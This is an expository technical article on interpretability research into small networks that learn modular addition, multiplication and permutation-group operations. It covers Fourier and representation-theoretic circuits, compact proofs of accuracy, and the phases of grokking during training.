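The phase φ_i is the same for a and b because constant attention treats the two inputs alike. The formulas fit well. For most neurons, one frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and over 98% of the variance in the output weights.

The output phase ψ_i is approximately twice the input phase φ_i. For frequency 12, one of the network's four key frequencies, a straight line fitted to the phases has an R² above 0.99.

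The input phases also cover the whole circle. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were scattered at random, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean, so the spacing is close to random, although the paper calls it roughly uniform.

He et al. found the same doubling in their network for p = 23. To test how well the phases balance, they averaged cos(mφ) and sin(mφ) over each cluster for m from 1 to 4, and all the averages were close to zero. This balance matters more than equal gaps because it makes the unwanted waves from different neurons cancel.

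### From a sum to an integral

Write s for w_k(a + b)/2. The two waves in the pre-activation combine into

2r_i cos(w_k(a − b)/2) cos(s + φ_i)

The first cosine is the same for every neuron in the cluster, so we can set it aside for now. The cluster's contribution to the logit of c is then

Σ 2r_i q_i ReLU[cos(s + φ_i)] cos(w_k c + 2φ_i)

Each term can be drawn as a rectangle. Its height is the ReLU value times the last cosine, and its width is proportional to r_i q_i. With many neurons whose phases cover the circle, the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

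I = ∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ, with φ running from −π to π.

This integral has an exact value, which takes four steps to find.

1. Substitute u = s + φ. The last cosine becomes cos(w_k c − 2s + 2u). The limits shift by s, but the integrand repeats every full turn, so we can still integrate from −π to π.
2. Expand that cosine into cos(w_k c − 2s) cos 2u − sin(w_k c − 2s) sin 2u.
3. Drop the sine term. ReLU(cos u) is the same at u and −u, while sin 2u changes sign, so their product integrates to zero. This leaves I = cos(2s − w_k c) ∫ ReLU(cos u) cos 2u du.
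4. Work out the remaining integral. ReLU(cos u) equals cos u between −π/2 and π/2 and is zero elsewhere. Since cos u cos 2u = ½(cos u + cos 3u), the result is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

Because 2s is w_k(a + b),

I = (2/3) cos(w_k(a + b − c))

A ReLU neuron receives a wave at half the angle of the sum, and the bend in ReLU adds a wave at twice that angle. This added wave scores the candidates, and the doubled output phases keep it and cancel the others. The number 2/3 measures how much of the added wave, cos 2u, is present in ReLU(cos u). Dividing 2/3 by π gives the second Fourier coefficient in the usual convention.

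The cosine we set aside, cos(w_k(a − b)/2), can be negative, which reverses the sign of every neuron's input. This is equivalent to shifting every φ by half a turn. That shifts 2φ by a full turn, so the integral doesn't change, and the cosine affects the logits only through its absolute value. This gives the pizza formula, before the correction from the neurons' weaker second frequencies.

He and colleagues ran an experiment that supports this account, although they didn't design it to test the integral. They replaced ReLU in their trained network with other functions, without retraining. With |x| or x², accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, it fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. The integral predicts this split because |cos u| and cos² u both contain a wave in 2u, while cos u contains only a wave in u, and cos³ u contains only waves in u and 3u.

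A few neurons are enough to see the approximation at work. Take 9 + 7 modulo 13 at frequency 1, so s is 221.5 degrees, and suppose the cluster has eight neurons of equal weight with phases 45 degrees apart. Four of them are silent. For the correct answer, 3, the others contribute:

| Phase φ | ReLU[cos(s + φ)] | cos(w_1 · 3 + 2φ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| 135° | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
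| 180° | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 225° | 0.06 | −0.99 | −0.06 |

The products add up to 0.94. Multiplying by the width of each rectangle, 2π/8, gives 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the exact integral. The neighbouring answers, 2 and 4, get 0.64 and 0.66 instead of the exact 0.59, so the correct answer still scores highest.

Networks that receive a and b side by side can have a different phase for each input. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) applies the same Fourier method to such a network for p = 97, extracting two input phases and one output phase per neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the two input phases are random and independent, and the output phase is their sum, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaging over both phases also removes the factor that depends on a − b, so a very wide network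 with these phases would have the logits of a clock. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that the correct logits of side-by-side networks depend very little on a − b.

### Bounding the error

A real network has a finite number of neurons, so its sum differs from the integral. *Modular addition without black-boxes* bounds the difference without running the network on any inputs.

It again splits ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2, and only the |x|/2 part needs a bound. The x/2 part contributes nothing to the integral, and because it is linear, its exact effect on the logits can be stored as just two lists of numbers, one for a and one for b.

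The next step sorts the neurons by phase and lays their rectangles end to end around the circle. Suppose that neuron i's rectangle covers the interval from v_(i−1) to v_i. Its height is the value of the curve at φ_i, while the true curve varies across the interval. For every choice of a, b and c, the curve's slope is at most 2 in either direction, so at a point x the rectangle and the curve differ by at most 2|x − φ_i|. Adding this up over the circle gives

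error ≤ 2 Σ ∫ |x − φ_i| dx, with x running from v_(i−1) to v_i in each term.

Each integral is ½[(v_i − φ_i)² + (v_(i−1) − φ_i)²] if φ_i lies inside its own rectangle, and half the absolute difference of the two squares if it lies outside. The paper's printed formula swaps these two cases. If the calculations used it as printed, the bounds below would have to be recomputed. The bound is small when the rectangles are narrow and close to their phases. The formula doesn't contain a, b or c, so one calculation covers every input. A further term accounts for output phases that aren't exactly doubled.

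The paper divides the error by the average size of the integral. Replacing the layer's output with zero would give a relative error of 1, so only a bound below 1 is informative.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The true errors are the stronger evidence for the integral. If 116 neurons had equal weights and random phases, their sum would typically differ from the integral by about a quarter of the integral's average size. The error for frequency 12 is only 5%, so training has balanced the phases and weights much better than chance, even though the gaps between phases look random.

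The proved bounds are 10 to 16 times larger than the true errors because they assume that the curve always moves away from the rectangle at the maximum slope and that the resulting errors never cancel. In the network, a region with too much rectangle area often lies next to one with too little, but the paper found no computationally efficient way to account for this cancellation.

The curve for |x| repeats every half turn, so overlaying the two halves of the circle makes the rectangles narrower. Without this step, the bound for frequency 12 would be 0.86. Without splitting ReLU, it would be about 1.3, which is worse than the bound of 1 from assuming that the output is zero.

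The bounds don't guarantee that the network gives the right answers. Suppose all four waves are equally tall and a = b, which is the easiest case for a pizza. The correct answer then leads the best wrong one by about 2.1 times the height of a single wave. The four bounds together allow each logit to be off by about 1.4 times that height, so opposite errors in the two logits could still put a wrong answer first.

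The paper reports on another 150 transformers, trained to check whether the main network was typical. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and a further 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. The later tests used only the 100 networks without exceptions. In 78 of them, the phase relation had an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. Only 54 passed the test for uniform spacing, which required the average gap to be larger than the standard deviation. This result is weak evidence for or against uniform spacing, because randomly scattered phases would pass at a single frequency only a little more than half the time.

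These 100 networks had 358 key frequencies in total. At 295 of these (82%), all the measured errors were below 0.1, and the median bound was 47% of the average size of the integral. The integral therefore describes most of these networks closely, but the 82% excludes the 51 networks that failed the first check.

All of these networks had constant attention. ReLU neurons could work the same way in the main network of Nanda and colleagues, at the three key frequencies where attention supplies no products, but the paper didn't test this.

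### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of judging an explanation by whether it leads to a bound that takes little computation to prove. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, without understanding it. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation, using what Gross and colleagues call a compact proof.

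Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, and its tightness by the ratio of the proved accuracy to the true accuracy. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the program has to use the worst case for that part. They call this "pessimal ablation".

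Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no ReLU layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. They wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees.

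| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst case | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the network's matrices as far as possible | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The proof in the second row takes about four million times less compute than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Because attention takes a weighted average, if the network is right on certain simplified versions of a sequence, which keep its largest and last numbers, it must be right on the original too. The next proof takes 16 times less compute than that but loses 25 points. It relies on attention depending almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, which is only approximately true.

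The bounds were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. At the same length, these proofs gave higher bounds for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) interprets tightness as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and compactness as a measure of its simplicity. A better explanation should improve the trade-off between them. Ablation experiments measure only accuracy, since a shorter description does not improve their results.

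*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to networks trained on other operations. It treats a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but it doesn't treat a loose bound as strong evidence against one, because the proof may rely on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The bounds for the integral, for example, are loose, at least ten times as large as the errors they cover.

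### Where the bounds become too loose

*Modular addition without black-boxes* does not extend the bound on the integral to the whole network. Its appendix lists what is missing, including the neurons' constant terms and the skip connection. Each missing part would add its own worst case to a bound that already can't guarantee the right answer. The appendix also describes the method as highly labour-intensive.

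Worst-case error bounds grow even faster over several steps. In the largest-number task, the table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Replacing the finished table with its strongest pattern causes only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. They had to assume that the four small errors combined in the worst possible way, so their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice.

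*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove the manual work by generating proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The paper outlines how to do this for any network with a crosscoder, but the errors again accumulate. If ε_l is the error bound after layer l, then

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_(l−1) + δ_l

where K_l is the most that layer l can stretch a difference between two inputs, and δ_l is the new error at that layer. If every layer could double a difference and added the same error δ, the bound after ten layers would be 1,023δ. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds within single layers of neurons but none for the whole model.

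Other researchers prove narrower results that cover only inputs close to a given example. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automatically search for circuits that provably agree with the full network on all such inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simpler networks that researchers substitute for a language model's layers to interpret them. They bound how far a substitute can differ from the original layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Their tools don't yet scale to a full model, so they check each layer separately.

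In GPT-2, the proved bounds grew towards the later layers. Ladner and Althoff also searched for inputs on which the two networks disagree, and the differences they found grew as well. The larger bounds therefore reflect a real loss of accuracy in the substitutes, in addition to overestimation in the proof. Retraining one substitute to lower its bound reduced the bound by about 90%.

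## Choosing the right transform for other operations

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) applies the DFT to the weights of one-layer transformers trained on a range of operations modulo 97. The networks trained on addition had a few strong frequencies. Multiplication modulo p also wraps round, but the networks trained on it had about equal strength at every frequency, in both W_E and W_L, with stronger cosines than sines. The algorithm for multiplication looked different and messier because the DFT is the wrong transform for that operation.

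### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

If p is prime, there is always a number g whose powers run through all the nonzero numbers modulo p. Mathematicians call g a generator. For p = 13, one generator is 2:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2, modulo 13 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 7 |

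The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, and the sum wraps round at 12 because 2¹² is 1 modulo 13. The logarithms of 9 and 7 are 8 and 11, which add up to 19, or 7 modulo 12, so 9 × 7 is 2⁷, which is 11 modulo 13. Multiplying directly gives 63, which is also 11 modulo 13.

A network can thus multiply with the same circuit that adds, as long as its embeddings hold waves in the logarithm of a:

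cos(2πk log a / (p − 1)) and sin(2πk log a / (p − 1))

These waves are the real and imaginary parts of multiplicative characters. To look for them, a researcher orders the columns of W_E by the discrete logarithms of their tokens and then applies the ordinary DFT. Zero has no discrete logarithm, so the researcher leaves out its column.

Nguyen did this for a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, using Nanda and colleagues' architecture and training settings.

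| | Numbers in their usual order | Numbers in order of logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of W_E | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies in W_E | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Using a different generator multiplies every logarithm by the same number, which only relabels the frequencies. The method therefore has no setting that a researcher could adjust until peaks appeared.

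Such waves should produce the flat spectrum seen in the usual order. With p = 13, the wave of frequency 6 in the logarithm alternates between 1 and −1 along the bottom row of the table above. With the numbers back in their usual order, and a value of 0 for the number 0, the DFT gives a strength of 0.55 at all six frequencies. The spectrum is also flat for each of the other frequencies in the logarithm if its cosine and sine are counted together.

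Logarithms can also explain why the cosines were stronger. The logarithm of −1 is (p − 1)/2, so going from a to −a moves a wave of frequency k by k half-turns. If k is even, the wave has the same value at a and −a, and its DFT in the usual order contains only cosines. If k is odd, it contains only sines. A bias towards cosines at every frequency would therefore mean that most of the strength lies at even frequencies in the logarithm. Three of the four frequencies in Nguyen's network are even. Training might favour even frequencies because they share a factor with p − 1, and McCracken and colleagues saw a similar bias when they trained networks to add modulo 66. But waves of even frequency have the same value at an answer and its negative, so only frequency 47 can separate the two in Nguyen's network.

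An experiment by Furuta and colleagues also suggests that the two operations share a circuit. They took a network that had learned addition, froze its attention and neurons, and trained new embeddings and output weights for multiplication. The new network generalised faster than one trained from scratch. Going from multiplication to addition also worked, but reusing one operation's embeddings for the other slowed learning. We would expect these results if only the lookup tables differ. Failures in this test are harder to interpret, because frozen layers from a subtraction network didn't even help a new network learn subtraction.

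Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. At p = 113, about 80% of the random seeds gave the same mechanism, and Nguyen doesn't describe what the others learned. Nguyen also reports no ablations, so the results show that the waves are present but not that the network depends on them. The clock and pizza algorithms would both produce these waves, so it is unclear which one the network runs, as it is for addition.

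### When some numbers have no inverse

Logarithms work for a prime modulus because every nonzero number has an inverse, a number you can multiply it by to get 1. If the modulus is composite, some nonzero numbers have no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12, so multiplication by 3 is not reversible. The last step of the circuit then fails too, because it compares the product with each candidate c by multiplying the product by the inverse of c, just as the addition circuit subtracts c from the sum.

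*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks solve modular multiplication by grouping numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, the class for 3 is {3, 6, 9, 12}. Within this class, 6 behaves like 1, since multiplying any member by 6 leaves it unchanged. Each member also has an inverse within the class, a number that multiplies with it to give 6. For example, the inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. The network can therefore identify the product's class and then compare the product only with the candidates in that class.

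This works for all classes if the modulus is square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. Otherwise a class may not be closed under multiplication. Modulo 4, for instance, the number 2 is alone in its class, but 2 × 2 is 0.

Chen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 165. Because 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, the numbers fall into eight classes, the largest of which contains the 80 numbers with an ordinary inverse. No single generator reaches all 80, so they used several to order the numbers. In each of the five classes they tested, a subset of the frequencies then held over 94% of the strength. They left out the three smallest classes, which have at most four members each. The result is most informative for the largest classes, because a class of eight or ten numbers has few frequencies to spread its strength over. They also report that attention behaves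 differently for different classes and that these local waves explain a large part of the logits. Most of the results come from a single random seed.

### Polynomials

Furuta and colleagues also trained networks on polynomials in a and b, and describe the results as mixtures of the patterns for addition and multiplication. For a² + b², the embeddings contained all frequencies with a bias towards cosines, as for multiplication, but W_L contained only a few frequencies, as for addition.

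A simpler reading is that the network adds a² and b² instead of a and b. The embeddings would then contain waves such as cos(w_k a²). The DFT spreads these evenly over all frequencies, with only cosine terms because a and −a have the same square. The answer c is an ordinary sum, so W_L stays sparse. The polynomial ab + a + b can be treated similarly. It equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, as Furuta and colleagues point out, so the waves should follow the logarithms of a + 1 and b + 1.

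| Operation modulo a prime | Waves for the inputs should follow | Waves for the answer should follow |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | a and b | c |
| ab | log a and log b | log c |
| ab + a + b | log(a + 1) and log(b + 1) | log(c + 1) |
| a² + b² | a² and b² | c |
| (a + b)² | a and b | √c |

The last three rows are predictions from the algebra. The published spectra are consistent with them, but Furuta and colleagues used only the ordinary DFT, so they did not test the predictions directly.

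For a² + ab + b², Furuta and colleagues found no clear pattern in the embeddings. They call this polynomial non-factorizable because it isn't a power of a + b or a − b. It does factor modulo 97, as (a + 36b)(a + 62b), but each factor contains both a and b. A network using these factors would have to do two additions and then a multiplication, which may be too much for a single layer. Relabelling the inputs can't turn the polynomial into one addition modulo 97, because every sum modulo 97 comes from 97 input pairs, while every nonzero value of this polynomial comes from 96.

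The missing pattern is weak evidence about the algorithm, however, because the analysed network had trained on 30% of the pairs and never generalised. Networks needed 80% of the pairs to learn this polynomial from scratch, so those trained on that many are the ones to examine for a circuit.

### Groups and representations

The numbers modulo p form a group under addition, and the nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a group under multiplication. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two members to give a member of the set. The rule must be associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). The set must also have an identity, which leaves every member unchanged when combined with it, and each member must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

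In some groups, such as S₅, the order in which elements are combined matters. S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. No relabelling can turn such a group into addition, because a + b always equals b + a.

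Fourier analysis still works if matrices replace the waves. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every member of the group so that the matrices multiply as the members combine:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

For addition modulo p, each frequency k assigns to every number a the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by the angle w_k a. Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, and the entries of the product give the angle-addition formulas for sine and cosine.

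A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, and their matrix entries replace sines and cosines in the group's Fourier transform. S₅ has seven, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squares of these sizes add to 120, so the transform turns 120 values into 120 coefficients.

### The representation account

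Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights give each candidate c the score tr ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

The trace is largest for the identity, and abc⁻¹ is the identity when c is the right answer. For addition, the score is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

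In S₅, the "standard" representation has 4 × 4 matrices, and the score is their trace, which equals the number of places where ab and c agree, minus one. The correct answer scores 4. The closest wrong answers differ from it by one swap, so they agree with it in three places and score 2. The "sign" representation gives a score of 1 if c differs from ab by an even number of swaps and −1 if it differs by an odd number, so it lowers the scores of those closest wrong answers. Adding the two scores raises the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 2 to 3, much as adding a second frequency increases the lead for addition.

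Chughtai and colleagues tested the account on a network with one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for the left and right inputs. The scores for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and the two representations accounted for almost all of both embedding matrices. Seven neurons belonged to the sign representation, 119 to the standard representation, and two never fired. Removing the part of the activations that matched the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of random guessing. Removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone did not change the loss.

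Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the analysis for seven groups, with four random seeds each, and found representations in the networks every time. The specific representations varied with the seed, even for the same group and architecture. The researchers call this weak universality, because the networks share a family of circuits but not the particular circuits. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), predicting which representations training will select is still an open problem.

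Step 2 is the weak point of the account. Only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons matched ρ(ab), and Chughtai and colleagues didn't show how ReLU neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup for S₅ and S₆ in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are subsets that are themselves groups. For example, the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that leave place 1 alone form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5. The cosets of a subgroup divide the group into parts of equal size.

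Stander and colleagues noticed that a typical neuron's input takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To measure this, they computed the variance within each coset, added up the results and divided by the neuron's total variance. For each neuron, they searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the best fit. For most neurons, the ratio was below one in a million.

A neuron of this kind can test whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 5. If the first rearrangement moves that object to place m, the second has to move the object in place m to place 5. The neuron assigns a value to each place, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It subtracts the value of place m from the value of the place whose object the second rearrangement moves to place 5. If the two places are the same, the values cancel and the neuron outputs zero. If the neuron fires,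 the combined rearrangement does not move 1 to 5, so the output weights lower the logits of all candidates that do.

ReLU lets only positive differences through, so a single neuron misses about half of the mismatches. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, and in 128 trained networks it lowered the average loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one lowered it to 0%, as also expected from the cancellation.

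"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" argues that most of the evidence for the representation account fits cosets just as well. The trace of the standard representation depends on the number of positions where the permutations ab and c agree. Each agreement corresponds to a coset that contains both, so the two accounts predict similar logits. Apart from the sign representation, the paper found no lookup tables of representation matrices in the weights and no matrix multiplication in the neurons.

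### How the two accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues trained 100 more networks on S₅ and found that both groups had described the neurons correctly. Every network they examined had neurons that used a single representation and were nearly constant on cosets. They prove that an input with both properties must have the form

bᵀρ(x)a

where a and b are now fixed vectors (bᵀ is b written as a row) and x is an input. The vector b belongs to a small set that the matrices ρ(x) only shuffle among themselves. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five vectors, one for each place.

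Their account adds an explanation of how the neurons work together. A complete circuit has one neuron for each pair of vectors in the set, and all of these neurons share the same a. For the standard representation, that makes 25 neurons. In the place example, a supplies the five values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and each neuron tests one possible move from place j to place i.

The correct answer always scores highest, even though each neuron misses half of the mismatches. A candidate loses points whenever a neuron for one of its five moves fires. For the correct answer, the two values match in all five tests, so it loses nothing. For a wrong answer, some of the five differences are not zero, but all five add up to zero because the same five values appear on both sides. At least one difference must therefore be positive, which makes a neuron fire. With the values above, a wrong answer loses between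 2 and 12 points.

No neuron or group of neurons has to multiply matrices in this circuit. The representation account correctly describes what the network uses and the approximate form of the logits, but its second step misdescribes the mechanism. The coset account describes the mechanism of one neuron well, but it doesn't determine the values or the output weights. Many choices of these would cancel in the right cases and still give a network that doesn't work.

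Wu and colleagues' circuit can account for two results that seem to contradict each other. Chughtai and colleagues extracted the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations almost perfectly, but Stander and colleagues failed to find them. In Wu and colleagues' circuit, one set of 25 neurons responds to each input through only four of the 16 dimensions that the standard matrices span. The embeddings in Chughtai and colleagues' network used all 16, so the network would need at least four sets with different vectors a, or 100 neurons. It had 119 standard neurons. A linear combination of enough sets can yield every entry of the matrix, even though no single neuron holds an entry.

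The new account also explains why, in the earlier data, networks learn the standard representation of S₅ much more often than the other one with 4 × 4 matrices. The other representation's smallest set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

### What the tests decided

Stander and colleagues' interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results support it only weakly. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction.

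Wu and colleagues then turned each account into a compact proof of accuracy. The proof from their own account builds an ideal version of the circuit and checks it on one input, which is enough because the ideal circuit treats all inputs alike. It then bounds how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. For 45% of the networks, this guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. The proof from the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

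The 45% is strong evidence for the circuit in those networks, but the 0% is only weak evidence against cosets, because a loose bound doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues' proof also failed for about half of the networks. In many of these, the value of *a* differed between neurons that should share it, or some of the pairs had no neuron. These networks fit both older descriptions, so neurons can have the right form without implementing the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe.

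*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. It proves that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation ρ, which the neuron uses through one pair of vectors, as in bᵀρ(x)a. The theorem applies to networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU and are trained on all pairs. It doesn't require b to come from a small set, so it gives no reason to expect cosets.

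### Which transform to try

The operation determines the transform, so a researcher should work out the transform from the algebra before looking at the weights. If relabelling the numbers turns the operation into addition, the ordinary DFT works once the numbers are in the new order. If some numbers have no inverse, the researcher first needs to sort them into classes. If swapping the inputs can change the answer, the group's irreducible representations replace frequencies. The inputs and the answers may need different orders, as they do for a² + b², so the researcher should test W_E and W_L separately.

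Representations are the better starting point because every finite group has them. Addition modulo a prime has only trivial subgroups and therefore no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues have to use approximate cosets. For groups like S₅, testing for cosets is also worthwhile, since the representation alone didn't reveal how the neurons work.

A sparse spectrum would be much weaker evidence if it were found by searching through many possible orders, just as a circle is when it is found by searching an embedding. The search would need a control, such as running the same search on an untrained network.

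A dense spectrum shows only that the weights are not simple in the basis a researcher has tried. The network may be using waves that appear only when the inputs are reordered, as in multiplication. It may have memorised its training pairs, as with a² + ab + b² at 30%. It may also have learned the operation with clear waves in the logits but not in W_E, as some of the networks trained with dropout did. Accuracy on unseen pairs identifies the memorising networks, so it is the first thing to check. If the network generalises, the next steps are to try the transform that fits the operation and examine the neurons and logits as well as the embeddings. There is some reason to think that the network works without waves only if all of these are dense, and even then an untested transform might reveal them.

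## Following the circuit through training and explaining why it forms

The measurements described so far concern finished networks, but they also work on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Measuring each checkpoint shows when the waves appear and when the answers start to depend on them, but not why training produces waves instead of some other solution. To explain that, researchers have studied simpler networks, where they can write down the weights or prove theorems about them.

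### Restricted and excluded loss

In a network that groks, the training loss is close to zero for thousands of epochs before the loss on unseen pairs falls. Neither curve shows what changes in between, so Nanda and colleagues repeated their frequency ablations of the logits at each checkpoint and computed two losses. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the 20 products that make up cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies from the logits.

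Excluded loss measures how much the training answers depend on the circuit. A memorised table should not favour particular waves, so its strength should be spread over all the terms. The five key frequencies account for at most 40 of the 12,768 terms that vary with the input. If the spread is even, removing those terms takes away about 0.3% of the strength, so a memorising network still gets its training pairs right, while a network that relies on the circuit no longer does. Restricted loss measures whether the circuit could already solve the task without interference from the rest of the network.

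### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues used these curves to divide the training of their main network into three phases.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Loss on unseen pairs | Stays high | Flat | Drops suddenly |

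The middle column covers 8,000 epochs in which the ordinary losses barely change, yet the network comes to rely on the key frequencies for its answers on the training data. The circuit has already formed by the time accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay. The Fourier circuit fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorising them requires, so weight decay favours it once the training loss is very small. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation, then drops sharply during cleanup, when the memorised part shrinks and stops interfering with the answers to unseen pairs. Reducing weight decay also delays grokking considerably, as this explanation predicts.

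Both measures need the key frequencies, which researchers can learn only from the finished network. A different random seed leads to different frequencies, so researchers can't compute these curves while a new network is still training. Nanda and colleagues also say that they have no way to predict when the jump will come. Choosing the frequencies in hindsight guarantees that restricted loss ends low, but it doesn't guarantee the real finding, which is that restricted loss starts to fall thousands of epochs before the loss on unseen pairs.

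He and colleagues followed a network for p = 23 with a measure that doesn't require knowing the final frequencies. They took the Fourier coefficients of each neuron's weights and divided the sum of their fourth powers by the square of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if a single coefficient has all the strength and 1/n if n coefficients share it equally. They also found three stages, but theirs were memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. In the first stage of generalisation, the loss on unseen pairs dropped sharply while the weights were still growing. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights were shrinking fast at that point, so shrinking weights are not a reliable sign of grokking.

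The network of He and colleagues adds the embeddings of a and b, so it has to give the same answer for (a, b) and its mirror image, (b, a). They trained it on 75% of the pairs, so about 72% of the unseen pairs had a mirror image in the training data, and a network that had only memorised the training pairs could get those right. The network first learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training data, while its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero. It learned those other pairs later. Studies of grokking should report accuracy separately for unseen pairs whose mirror images are also unseen.

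### The Fourier fraction

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, introduced a measure that replaces the key frequencies with knowledge of the task. Take one hidden neuron's outputs for all p² pairs, and replace each output with the average over the p pairs that have the same sum. This leaves the part of the output that depends only on a + b. The Fourier fraction is

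A_H = (variance of these averages, added up over all neurons) / (variance of the original outputs, added up over all neurons)

A_H is 1 if every neuron's output depends only on a + b, and 0 if the averaging leaves no variation. Its name comes from the way any function of a + b can be written as a constant plus waves in a + b. A researcher can compute A_H at any time during training, but only if they have all the pairs and know that the answer depends on the sum.

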